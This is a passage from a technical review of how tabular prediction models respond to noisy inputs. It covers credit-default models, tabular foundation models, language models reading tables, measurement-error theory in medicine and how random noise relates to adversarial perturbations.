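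### What an ArPPV of 0.42 means

Prakash and colleagues do not state the scale of these figures. They describe the predictions as probabilities, but a typical change of 42 percentage points is hardly possible when the predicted risks average about 22%. Changes that large would also have ruined the ranking of the customers, yet XGBoost, which has an even higher ArPPV, still ranked them well.

Log-odds are more plausible, although 0.42 is surprisingly large on that scale too. Suppose the logistic regression uses the numeric columns without transforming them, with coefficients $b$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data. Noise with the same correlations has covariance $s^2\Sigma$, so the standard deviation of the change in log-odds is

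$$\sqrt{s^2\,b^\top\Sigma\,b}=s\cdot\text{sd}(b^\top x),$$

which is the noise size times the spread of the log-odds across customers. For a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.745, that spread is about 1 (if the log-odds are roughly normal among defaulters and among the rest). Noise of size 5% should therefore move the log-odds by about 0.05, an eighth of the reported figure.

The most likely reason for the difference is the extra noise in the whole-number columns. These include the latest payment-status code, which received much more than 5% noise and is among the three most important predictors in both the logistic regression and XGBoost. A transformed predictor could also have contributed. Either way, the ArPPV values are useful only for comparing the three models with one another.

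Even that comparison can mislead if it is made in log-odds. A model that separates defaulters from other customers more accurately has more widely spread log-odds, so the same noise moves them further even if the model is perfectly smooth. By the same rough calculation, the clean AUCs alone would make XGBoost 19% more volatile than logistic regression and the network 11% more volatile. The measured differences are 23% and 18%, so much of the extra volatility may come from better discrimination rather than jaggedness.

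### How the ranking depends on the noise

XGBoost was the most, the second most or the least volatile of the three models, depending on what was perturbed:

| Perturbed predictors | Noise | Models from least to most volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 5%, raw | Logistic regression, network, XGBoost |
| Categorical | every size tested | XGBoost, logistic regression, network |
| Both | 5% raw for numeric, 20% for categorical | Logistic regression, XGBoost, network |
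| Both | larger | XGBoost, logistic regression, network |

When only the numeric predictors were noisy, XGBoost was clearly the most volatile at small noise sizes. The network's volatility rose faster and was almost as high at 5% noise. Under adaptive noise, XGBoost's volatility approached that of logistic regression as the noise grew. One would expect this pattern if XGBoost's predictions change in jumps, because larger errors cross several jumps that partly cancel.

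The network relied on sex, education and marital status more than the other two models did, which explains why it was so sensitive to changes in them. But a bank rarely records a customer's sex incorrectly, and it may know bill amounts exactly because it issues the bills. So none of the four rankings is right for every lender.

### XGBoost stayed the most accurate

Prakash and colleagues also calculated AUC on each noisy copy of the test set. XGBoost and the network lost more AUC than logistic regression, but XGBoost still had the highest AUC under both raw and adaptive noise. Before noise was added, its AUC was 0.033 higher than logistic regression's, so it could lose considerably more and remain ahead. Under raw noise, XGBoost's AUC also varied the least across the noisy copies.

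The percentages in one of the paper's tables imply a test set of about 6,000 customers, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.008. If two models' AUCs are correlated at 0.8 across samples of customers, the standard error of their difference is about 0.005. On clean data, XGBoost's lead over logistic regression is more than six times that standard error, and its lead of 0.013 over the network is between two and three times. These figures leave out the uncertainty from fitting each model, which could matter for the smaller lead.

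Prakash and colleagues preferred XGBoost because it was accurate and its volatility was acceptable. A lender that mainly wants to rank applicants would probably make the same choice, but one that has to explain why correcting a typing error changed a customer's predicted risk might prefer logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

### Tracing XGBoost's volatility to the latest bill

Prakash and colleagues investigated why XGBoost was the most volatile model at small noise sizes. They perturbed the numeric predictors by 2% and compared the 10% of customers whose predictions were most volatile with the rest, using the population stability index to measure how much each predictor's distribution differed between the two groups. For XGBoost under raw noise, the latest bill amount had the highest finite index, 1.51. The same predictor's index was 2.01 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the network,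 so a high index did not indicate a fault specific to XGBoost. Under adaptive noise, the latest payment-status code ranked above the bill amount.

The results were clearer when only one predictor was perturbed at a time. When only the latest bill was noisy, XGBoost was much more volatile than the other two models under both kinds of noise. Its partial dependence plot for that column was jagged, and its predictions reversed direction several times within the range of the noise. The network learned a similar overall response, but it was smoother, with few or no reversals.

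Most bills are small, and adaptive noise is much smaller than raw noise in that range, but XGBoost was still more volatile there than the other models. Its volatility therefore doesn't come only from adding too much noise to a skewed column.

One of the payment amounts caused trouble for a different reason, a sharp transition in XGBoost's predictions at low values. Under raw noise, many of the volatile predictions also reversed direction. Adaptive noise removed most of these reversals, but customers with low payments still had more volatile predictions under XGBoost than under the other models. Prakash and colleagues attribute the raw-noise result to a mixture of justified sensitivity and instability.

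They suggest monotonicity constraints as a remedy but did not test them. It isn't obvious which direction to impose for the bill amount, because a large bill may mean that a customer is struggling with debt or that a reliable customer has a high credit limit. Refitting XGBoost with a smoother response to the bill amount alone would show how much of its AUC depends on the jagged detail in its current response.

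### Foundation models with noisy labels or useless columns

Since 2024, many new tests of robustness on tables have concerned tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is a prominent example. These are networks trained once on a very large number of tables, which are often simulated. An analyst supplies labelled training rows together with new cases, and the model predicts outcomes for the new cases without being refitted. Because the training rows are part of the input, an error in one of those rows can change a prediction even though the model's parameters stay the same.

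Papers on these models use "robustness to noise" for different tests, and in several of them the noise is in the labels. *TabPFN* (2025) compares the model of the same name with a nearest-neighbour model and linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, on simulated data. With 30% label noise and at least 5,000 training rows, TabPFN was almost as accurate as the best possible classifier. It was generally more robust than the other two models.

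Random label flips do less damage in theory than one might think. If a case's true probability of default is $p$ and a clerk flips every label with probability $\rho$, the recorded probability of default is

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,p .$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, this rises with $p$ and equals 50% exactly when $p$ does, so the best ranking and the best decision at a threshold of 50% are the same as without noise. But differences in probability between cases shrink, to 40% of their true size when $\rho=0.3$, so a model needs more rows to detect them. A good result on this test shows that the model averages well over many labels, but not how it responds to an error in a predictor, such as an applicant's mistyped income.

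*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, tests it on six real tables with little noise of their own. The test replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones, and the model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods. The paper also argues that the model's good results on ordinary benchmarks already demonstrate resilience, since real tables contain noise. But in an ordinary benchmark, the predictors are usually as noisy in the training rows as in the test rows, so a model can learn the relationship between the noisy predictors and the outcome. A perturbation test adds errors that the training rows did not have.

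Irrelevant columns are another form of noise. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN simulated tables in which only two columns were related to the outcome. With 1,500 training rows, AUC stayed high as they increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512. It also stayed high when they flipped up to 35% of the labels in a table with 6,000 rows and 16 columns.

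In another test, up to 128 of the 512 columns were nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. AUC did not fall, but TabPFN shifted some of its attention (the weight it gives to each column) to these transformed columns. Hu and Ghelichi did not test whether this shift makes TabPFN more or less sensitive to input noise. The effect depends on whether a model adds up near-copies or relies on the differences between them, as in the example of the two income columns.

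*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compares TabPFN with XGBoost, on 49 classification tables with ten random seeds each. In a condition labelled "noise_pad", which suggests that columns of noise were added to the tables, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821. TabPFN's lead barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.024, so useless columns did not favour either model much.

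### Foundation models with noisy predictors

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, included a test with noise in the predictors themselves. They wanted to know whether TabPFN-3 needs all 24 of the layers that compare new cases with the training rows. They compared the standard model with a "shared-weight" version that applies one of the trained layers again and again in place of the distinct ones. On ten tables, the standard model was more accurate on average by these amounts:

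| Condition | Standard model's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.088 |
| 20% label noise | 0.090 |
| Feature noise | 0.048 |
| Half the training rows | 0.091 |

Noise in the predictors cut the standard model's accuracy lead over the shared-weight version by 0.040, almost half, so the standard model must have lost that much more accuracy. Label noise left the lead unchanged. The effect of predictor noise looks like the pattern in the Taiwanese data, where the more accurate models also lost more.

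The decline in the standard model's average lead, however, comes entirely from three tables (balance-scale, vehicle and car) on which the shared-weight version did badly even without noise. On those three, noise reduced the average lead from 0.250 to 0.093. On the other seven, the average lead rose from 0.018 to 0.028.

The experiment has two further limits as evidence about complexity. The shared-weight version is a damaged copy of the standard model, not a simpler model trained to work well. Also, in reporting the results, Gong and colleagues don't say how large the feature noise was or whether it affected the training rows, the test rows or both, so the experiment may not have been a perturbation test.

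*Xiaomi-TabLDM* reports results on ordinary data from the 13 regression tables in TabArena, a public benchmark. The foundation model TabPFN-3 fell short of the best model for each table by 2.4% on average, compared with 9.0% for a tuned ensemble of XGBoost models and 40% for a linear model. With leads this large, foundation models could be considerably more volatile than XGBoost and still be more accurate with noisy inputs. Leaderboards like this one do not measure how much of the lead remains when inputs are noisy. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) examines deliberate attacks, which are a separate problem from noise.

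### Language models that fit tables

Some analysts give a table to a general-purpose language model as text and ask it to predict the outcome for a new row. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested how much the predictions depend on how the table is written. They simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten predictors plus a small random error. They then changed the column names, column order, row order, text format and number of decimal places, none of which affects the relationship to be learned.

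The largest effect came from renaming the columns from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. With ten example rows in the prompt, this changed GPT-4o-mini's average absolute error by 82%. The change was probably an increase, because a fall of 82% would be hard to believe with only ten examples. An increase of that size would raise the error from 0.87 to 1.59, the same as the error from predicting the average outcome for every case. Reversing the order of the examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. When Liu and colleagues told the model that the order had no meaning, the error was still 1.26.

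Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 4,000 rows reduced its error to between 0.12 and 0.13, but changing the text format still altered it by up to 24%. TabPFN's error changed by an average of 0.20% to 3.04%, depending on the change and the number of training rows. The errors of a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) and a small neural network changed by at most 0.15%.

Unlike most of these changes, rounding the values from 15 to 10 decimal places is similar to adding noise to the predictors. It moves a value by at most $5\times10^{-11}$, when the predictors have a standard deviation of 1, but it changed GPT-4o-mini's error by up to 5.7% in the tests with normally distributed predictors. A numerical model would respond this much only if its function were extremely steep or had jumps. A language model reads a number as a sequence of text fragments, so removing five digits changes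 its input substantially even though the value is practically the same.

Liu and colleagues measured changes in average error, which can understate how much individual predictions change. To rule out randomness in the generated text, they also ran the same prompts twice and compared predictions case by case. In all but two settings, the irrelevant changes shifted the predictions significantly more than rerunning the same prompts did.

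The two language models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The results show that a bank using a language model in this way should test the effects of changes in wording and layout as well as errors in the values. They don't show how large those effects would be with a current model.

### How general the complexity effect is

Comparisons between families are a weak test of whether complexity causes sensitivity, because the families differ in several ways at once. XGBoost's predictions change in jumps while the network's change gradually, the network relied more on the categories, and both distinguished defaulters from non-defaulters better than logistic regression did. The Taiwanese study also includes only one tuned model from each family, so it can't show whether a smaller XGBoost model would have been less volatile or a larger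 network more volatile.

Experiments that vary complexity within one model family are more informative. On the California housing data, extra boosting rounds raised the error on noisy inputs, and in the simulated credit data, deeper trees were more fragile. These results support the fairly narrow claim that when extra trees or depth add fine detail to a boosted model, its predictions usually become more sensitive to small errors in numeric predictors.

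Tuning makes the differences between families harder to interpret. Analysts usually choose settings by performance on clean validation data, which doesn't penalize a flexible model for fitting detail that is useless when inputs are noisy. Logistic regression has few settings that could have this effect. An XGBoost model tuned on noisy validation data might have been less volatile than the one in the Taiwanese study, with little loss of AUC.

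Foundation models often have a different advantage, because many average their predictions over several versions of a table, with shuffled columns or different preprocessing. Averaging can remove spurious jumps from any model's predictions, so a fair comparison would also average several boosted models. Parameter count is not a useful guide here either, because TabPFN-3 has the same 53 million parameters for every table.

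The evidence that complex models' predictions change more under noise is stronger than the evidence that they perform worse than simple models. In the Taiwanese data, the simplest model was the least volatile under numeric noise but the least accurate on clean data, and XGBoost still outperformed it when the inputs were noisy. Boosted trees were also among the most robust models in the 2026 benchmark of virtual sensors. These results don't establish a general ranking, because one comes from a single credit dataset and the other from sensors with larger faults. But both are evidence against choosing a linear model only because the inputs contain small errors.

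## Measurement error in predictors when a model is in use

A perturbation test usually takes records that the tester treats as correct and adds errors that average zero and are unrelated to the outcome. Real data can differ in all three respects. Applicants may mostly overstate their incomes, a bank may check an applicant's figures more carefully when it doubts that the applicant will repay, and the original test records contain mistakes too. Most research on how such errors affect predictions comes from medicine, where studies and clinics often measure the same quantity with different instruments.

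### Kinds of measurement error

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, relate the recorded value $w$ to the true value $x$ by an equation of the form

$$w=\psi+\theta x+u,$$

where $u$ is random error with mean zero. If $\psi=0$ and $\theta=1$, the error is classical. For example, repeated readings from the same scale scatter around a patient's true weight. The error is systematic if a new blood glucose monitor reads too high by a constant amount ($\psi>0$), or if heavier people understate their weight by more than lighter people do ($\theta<1$).

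Differential error is measurement error that depends on the outcome. People who have fallen ill may search their memories harder than healthy people and report more past exposure to a hazard. This widens the gap between the two groups' recorded values, so it can raise AUC in the study. The gain disappears when the model is in use, because nobody knows yet who will fall ill. Differential error can also begin after a clinic adopts a model. Doctors who know that the model relies on weight may weigh the patients they are worried about and record the weight that other patients report.

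A fourth kind is Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the recorded one. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) gives the example of assigning everyone in a group the same value.

### What random error costs a linear model

Suppose $y$ equals $bx$ plus unpredictable error, where $x$ and $y$ are centred on zero, and $x$ is recorded as $w=x+u$, where $u$ is classical measurement error. A model fitted on exact values of $x$ has slope $b$, so using $w$ in place of $x$ adds $b^2\,\text{var}(u)$ to its mean squared error.

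If the analyst fits the model on noisy values instead, the slope is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(w,y)}{\text{var}(w)}=Lb,\qquad L=\frac{\text{var}(x)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(u)}.$$

$L$ is the reliability ratio, and the shrinking of the slope is known as attenuation. The extra error of this model on noisy values is $bx-Lb(x+u)=b(1-L)x-Lbu$. Because $(1-L)\,\text{var}(x)=L\,\text{var}(u)$, its mean square simplifies to

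$$b^2(1-L)^2\,\text{var}(x)+L^2b^2\,\text{var}(u)=L\,b^2\,\text{var}(u).$$

With $\text{var}(x)=1$ and $\text{var}(u)=0.25$, the reliability is 0.8, and the four combinations of training data and data in use give these results:

| Fitted on | Used on | Added squared error | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Exact values | 0 | 1 |
| Exact values | Noisy values | $0.25b^2$ | 0.8 |
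| Noisy values | Noisy values | $0.20b^2$ | 1 |
| Noisy values | Exact values | $0.04b^2$ | 1.25 |

The last column concerns calibration, the agreement between predictions and average outcomes. If a bank's model is well calibrated, 8% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 8% will default. The calibration slope is the coefficient from regressing outcomes on predictions, or on the predicted log-odds in logistic regression. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. In this linear example, the slope equals the reliability in use divided by the reliability in training.

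Refitting reduces the error more as the noise grows. At $\text{var}(u)=1$, the noise adds $b^2$ to the error of the model fitted on exact values, as much as predicting the average outcome for everybody would add, but only half of that to the error of the refitted model.

### Equal noise in training and use

Correcting an attenuated slope is appropriate for estimating how strongly default depends on true income, but it makes predictions from noisy values less accurate. In the example above, restoring the slope from $0.8b$ to $b$ raises the added error on noisy values from $0.20b^2$ to $0.25b^2$.

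*Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques* (Spicker, Nazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument from a textbook by Carroll and colleagues that prediction doesn't require correcting for measurement error. A bank can predict default directly from recorded income, even if it differs from true income, because the bank knows the recorded figure exactly. The argument holds only if the errors have the same distribution in training and in use.

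An experiment with tree-based models supports this. In *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) modified BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, to also estimate the true predictor values. They tested it on four simulated functions of one predictor, with a noise size of one third. On exact test values, the modified model had the lowest median error for every function. On noisy test values, it predicted about as well as ordinary BART.

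One of the four functions jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. In that simulation, a case recorded at −0.05 has a positive true value about 32% of the time, so the best prediction for it is −0.36. A model that has recovered the true function predicts −1 and makes a large error whenever the true value is positive. McCoy and colleagues also attribute the modified model's lack of advantage to cases near the jump.

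Equal noise still reduces accuracy, and it can remove the advantage of a flexible model. In a simulation by Spicker and colleagues, a neural network clearly outperformed linear regression with exact predictors, but the two performed about equally well with noisy ones. The researchers also predicted the blood pressure of 10,554 US adults from their reported sodium and potassium intake and several accurately known predictors. The best network had a lower squared error than a carefully built regression on the training data (128.3 against 132.3), but both had an error of 142.1 on the test data.

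### When the precision of the measurements changes

Luijken and colleagues simulated applying a logistic regression to predictors measured differently from those in its training data, which they call measurement heterogeneity. In each of 432 scenarios with one or two predictors, they fitted a model to 2,000 cases and tested it on 2,000 new cases from the same population, so only the measurements differed. They repeated this 10,000 times. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. Some scenarios also included systematic or differential error.

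The Brier score is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities.

| Training data | Test data | AUC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More precise | More precise | 0.745 | 1 | 0.204 |
| More precise | Less precise | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.257 |
| Less precise | Less precise | 0.655 | 1 | 0.230 |
| Less precise | More precise | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.220 |

(The rows with equal precision give scores on the training data themselves, but with 2,000 cases and a single predictor, overfitting hardly affects them.)

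AUC depends only on the precision of the test data here, because changing the slope of a one-predictor model does not change how it ranks cases. The Brier score also depends on the precision of the training data. About half of the simulated cases had the outcome, and predicting 50% for everybody would score 0.25. The model fitted on precise data and used on noisy data scored slightly worse than that, although it ranked cases better than chance. A model fitted on equally noisy data scored 0.230.

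Better measurements can also worsen calibration. When the test data were more precise than the training data, the Brier score improved from 0.230 to 0.220, but refitting the model would have lowered it to 0.204. A bank that makes its data entry more accurate should therefore refit its model.

A constant shift is harder to notice. When the noise was equal but every test value was too high by 0.25, AUC stayed at 0.700 and the Brier score rose only from 0.218 to 0.219. The predicted log-odds were too high by about 0.15 on average, enough to turn a predicted risk of 8% into 9.2%.

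With differential error, AUC could rise or fall. Doubling the noise variance in the test data only for people who had the outcome lowered AUC from 0.706 to 0.655, and halving it raised AUC to 0.730. Calibration was poor either way, with slopes of 0.55 and 1.29.

These noise sizes, 50% to 200%, are much larger than those in most perturbation tests. At a noise size of 5%, the reliability of an exactly measured predictor falls from 1 to 0.9975, so a linear model's calibration hardly changes. Yet noise of that size doubled the error of a boosted model on the California housing data. The fine detail in the boosted model can explain this increase, which is too large to come from attenuation.

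Large differences in measurement occur in practice. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (2021) combined data from studies that used different methods to measure D-dimer, a blood marker that helps doctors diagnose clots. The marker's coefficient and diagnostic accuracy both varied substantially between studies.

### Estimating the effect before a model is in use

A test set may share the training data's measurement method when the clinic that will use the model does not. For this situation, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, proposed a method with seven steps:

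1. State what the model should predict, for whom and from which measurements.
2. Check whether the test data and the future users measure the predictors in the same way.
3. Choose one predictor whose measurement will differ.
4. Write down an equation that links the two measurements.
5. Search the literature for plausible values of $\psi$, $\theta$ and the standard deviation of $u$.
6. Simulate the new measurements and score the model on them.
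7. Report the results with the test results.

Their example is a model that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes within six years from age, body mass index (BMI), triglycerides and fasting glucose. The test data covered 15,464 people whose BMI came from a medical examination. A clinic might instead calculate BMI from self-reported height and weight. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012) had simulated this source of error for another diabetes model in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*. Luijken and colleagues used published comparisons to set $\psi$ between −1 and 0, $\theta$ between 0.9 and 1, and the standard deviation of the noise at no more than 1.5. With the lowest values of $\psi$ and $\theta$, a true BMI of 25 would be recorded as 21.5 on average.

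The AUC hardly changed from 0.87, but calibration did change, and Luijken and colleagues report that predicted risks could be about 1.5 times too high. The direction is puzzling, because understated BMI should make predicted risks too low, and in the paper's simulations an upward shift in the predictor led to overestimated risks. The size of the effect may still be right. Because the average predicted risk was about 1%, Luijken and colleagues doubted that the error would change clinical decisions. An overestimate of the same proportion would matter much more to a lender who sets interest rates from predicted risks of 8%.

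Steps 4 to 6 are a perturbation test with noise based on evidence about real errors. The shift and the change of scale are the important additions, because mean-zero noise, such as PiML's default, leaves them out. A tester who looked only at AUC would also miss most of the effect. The method's main weakness is that step 5 needs published comparisons, which may not exist for a given predictor. The example also treats only BMI as noisy, although glucose could be noisy too, since patients may not always fast properly before the test.

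### Noise in health records

Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, studied errors in diagnosis codes using the records of 6,794 Americans aged 55 or over, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. Each predictor was a yes-or-no column for a group of diagnoses. They altered between 5% and 30% of the data in three ways. The first method flipped values completely at random, the second flipped values in some columns for patients who had many diagnoses in the other columns, and the third only changed "no" to "yes".

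They fitted logistic regression, XGBoost and a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin) to each of the 18 noisy data sets. As the noise increased, AUC and accuracy fell for all three models under all three methods.

Khademi and colleagues altered the whole data set before fitting, so the models were both trained and scored on noisy data. They describe no separate test set and no test of a model fitted on the original records and then applied to noisy ones. The experiment therefore measures how much information about dementia remains in the noisy codes. This corresponds to the loss $Lb^2\,\text{var}(u)$ of the refitted linear model. A model's brittleness would show only if its inputs changed after fitting, so this experiment could not detect it, although Khademi and colleagues interpret the similar results for the three models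 as a sign that brittleness is not the problem.

Flipping 5% of values at random reduced the ten largest logistic regression coefficients from an average of 0.75 to 0.24. The coefficient for tuberculosis fell from 0.83 to 0.05, while another fell only from 0.75 to 0.64. Differences in how common the diagnoses are could explain the uneven drops, because a 5% flip rate is a much more severe test for rare diagnoses than for common ones. If 1% of patients have a diagnosis, flipping 5% of the column leaves 5.9% of patients with the code, and only 16% of those codes are correct. If 30% of patients have the diagnosis, 89% of the codes are still correct.

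### Adding noise to records that already contain errors

The records used in a perturbation test already contain measurement errors, so adding noise measures the effect of further error. Suppose the bank fitted the linear model with slope $0.8b$ to noisy records and tests it on equally noisy ones. The "clean" test error already includes $0.20b^2$ from the errors in those records. Adding independent noise with the same variance as those errors raises the test error by another $(0.8b)^2\times0.25=0.16b^2$. This increase measures the effect of records becoming noisier than they were in training and excludes the effect of the existing errors.

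The amount of noise the tester should add depends on how accurate new applications will be compared with the archive. If both are equally noisy, the ordinary test score already measures performance under that noise, so the tester should add none. If income errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 in the archive and 1,500 in new applications, the tester should add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}500^2-1{,}000^2}$, or about 1,120, provided that the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true values.

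Analysts can sometimes extrapolate to estimate a model's error on more accurate records. Luijken and colleagues mention simulation-extrapolation, in which the analyst adds noise in several steps and follows the trend backwards. In the linear example, going back by one dose gives $0.20b^2-0.16b^2=0.04b^2$, exactly the model's added error on true values. Extrapolation is riskier for boosted trees, because their error can rise steeply with the first small amount of noise and then level off.

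Errors in the archive also blur the relationship between income and default, which limits the true detail that a model can learn. Errors of about 1,000 almost erase a pattern that repeats every 2,000. If an XGBoost model trained on such records has peaks and troughs at that spacing, they are almost certainly spurious. The exception is a pattern caused by a rule that applies to the recorded value, such as a state guarantee that depends on the income on file.

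### Finding a realistic noise size

Repeated measurements show how large the random errors are. If two clerks independently enter the income from the same payslips, the variance of the difference between their entries is $2\,\text{var}(u)$. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1,400, the errors therefore have a standard deviation of about 990. With 200 payslips and roughly normal errors, this estimate has a standard error of about 5%. The correlation between the two sets of entries estimates the reliability.

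The repeated measurements should be close together in time, as McCoy and colleagues advise, so that the quantity itself does not change between them. If the bank compared this year's income with last year's, it would count pay rises as measurement errors.

Repeated measurements cannot reveal an error that they share. For example, two forms will agree if an applicant exaggerates their income by 10% on both. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (2017) notes that researchers who suspect systematic error need a second, more trustworthy instrument for some of the participants, even if that instrument is imperfect. A bank could obtain tax records for a few hundred applicants and regress the recorded incomes on them. The intercept and slope estimate $\psi$ and $\theta$, and the scatter around the line gives the size of the noise. If the tax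 records also contain errors, the slope will be too low and the scatter too large.

Some quantities have no good reference measurement. Spicker and colleagues list only four biomarkers of diet whose errors are purely random. These measure energy, sodium, potassium and protein intake, and all are expensive.

Repeated measurements can also reduce the noise. The average of $k$ measurements with independent errors has an error variance of $\text{var}(u)/k$, so averaging two measurements lowers the refitted linear model's added error from $0.20b^2$ to $0.11b^2$. Collecting more cases does not lower this error. In Spicker and colleagues' simulations, networks predicted better when the measurements came from fewer people with more repeats each, though only with totals of 60,000 or 120,000 measurements and not with 12,000. But a model fitted on two-day averages also needs two days of records for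 every new patient. With only one day, its inputs are noisier than in training and its predictions will be too extreme.

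## Random noise and adversarial perturbations

A careless clerk introduces errors into a loan application at random, but an applicant who wants the loan may look for the change that lowers the predicted risk the most. Random noise rarely produces that change, so a model that barely responds to noise can still be easy to manipulate. How easy it is to manipulate depends on the number of predictors and the shape of the fitted function.

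### Why random changes do less damage

Take a linear score $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, such as the log-odds in logistic regression. A change $\delta$ in the predictors moves it by

$$w^\top\delta=\|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the weight vector $w$. An adversary who may make a change of length $e$ chooses $\theta=0$ and moves the score by $e\|w\|$. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, because the squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and a random direction favours none of them. A random change of the same length therefore typically moves the score by

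$$\frac{e\|w\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

The worst change has about five times the effect of the random one with the 23 predictors of the Taiwanese credit-card data, and about 55 times the effect with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image.

The gap between adversarial and random changes can be even smaller if the limit applies to each predictor separately. An adversary who can change each predictor by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, while independent errors of size $\varepsilon$ typically move it by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the first is $\sqrt d$ times the second. If the model relies almost entirely on three predictors with similar weights, the factor is only about 1.7, regardless of the total number of predictors.

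### Estimating the distance to the nearest error

For a yes-or-no decision, the natural measure of adversarial robustness is the distance $r$ from an input to the nearest input that would change the decision. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for inputs with $d$ dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as $r$ to change the decision.

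For a single random direction, the theorem gives only loose bounds on the required length. When the confidence parameter is 0.05, they are 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt d\,r$, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. The bounds are much tighter for an adversary who can search freely within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Once $m$ reaches a few hundred, the required length is close to $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, so an adversary limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the worst-case one.

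For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem also requires a nearly flat boundary. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, a ball with a radius of 500 times $r$ must be able to touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The theorem does not cover decision trees, whose boundaries have corners. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks of the time, with $m$ between 1% and 100% of $d$. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted lengths.

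Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a similar picture to estimate $r$ from a noise test. Suppose the wrong answers fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input then causes an error with probability $\mu=\Phi_N(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

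$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi_N^{-1}(\mu).$$

For example, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of inputs $d$, but the typical length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt d$, does. With 3,072 inputs, the noise length is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. With 23 inputs, the noise length is 0.48, so the nearest error is only about twice as close.

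Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find was close to the formula's prediction. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' error rates under noise would suggest, and that strangely shaped boundaries aren't needed to explain them.

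The estimate can still be wrong for a single case. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a poodle, which implied an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

The formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest wrong decision when wrong predictions are confined to a narrow range of inputs. Suppose a boosted model wrongly refuses an applicant only if the recorded income is between 400 and 420 above the true one. Errors with a standard deviation of 1,000 fall in this range 0.73% of the time, so the formula puts the nearest wrong decision 2,440 away, about six times the actual distance of 400.

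The estimate that assumes a flat boundary can also be too low. If the wrong answers surrounded an image at the same distance on all sides, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ would be compatible with a distance of 5.7 instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues found that one network trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits had become more robust to small adversarial perturbations but did no better under noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

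A related bound holds for every model, including trees. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi_N^{-1}(\mu)$. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original case may be farther from the nearest error.

### Memorised wrong labels

An interpolating model, which fits its training data exactly, can create small regions of wrong predictions when it reproduces wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that this can leave nearly every case open to attack even when error on clean data is low. They define adversarial error as the share of cases for which some permitted change to the input leads to a wrong prediction.

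Suppose applicants fall into 100 equally common groups, each contained in a ball of radius $\rho$, and everyone in a group has the same true class. Suppose also that 1% of the labels in the bank's archive have been flipped at random. With 76,000 training cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every group contains a wrong label. An interpolating model reproduces each wrong label at its training point, which is within $2\rho$ of every member of the group. An adversary who can move an applicant by $2\rho$ can therefore always obtain a wrong prediction. The clean error may still be close to zero, because the model can confine each wrong prediction to a tiny region around the mislabelled case. A test that perturbs inputs with random noise would miss these regions too, because the noise would almost never land in them.

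The assumption that each group has a single true class is doubtful for loans, since similar applicants often have different outcomes. An interpolating model would then predict both classes within a group even without clerical errors, but it would be less clear which predictions were wrong.

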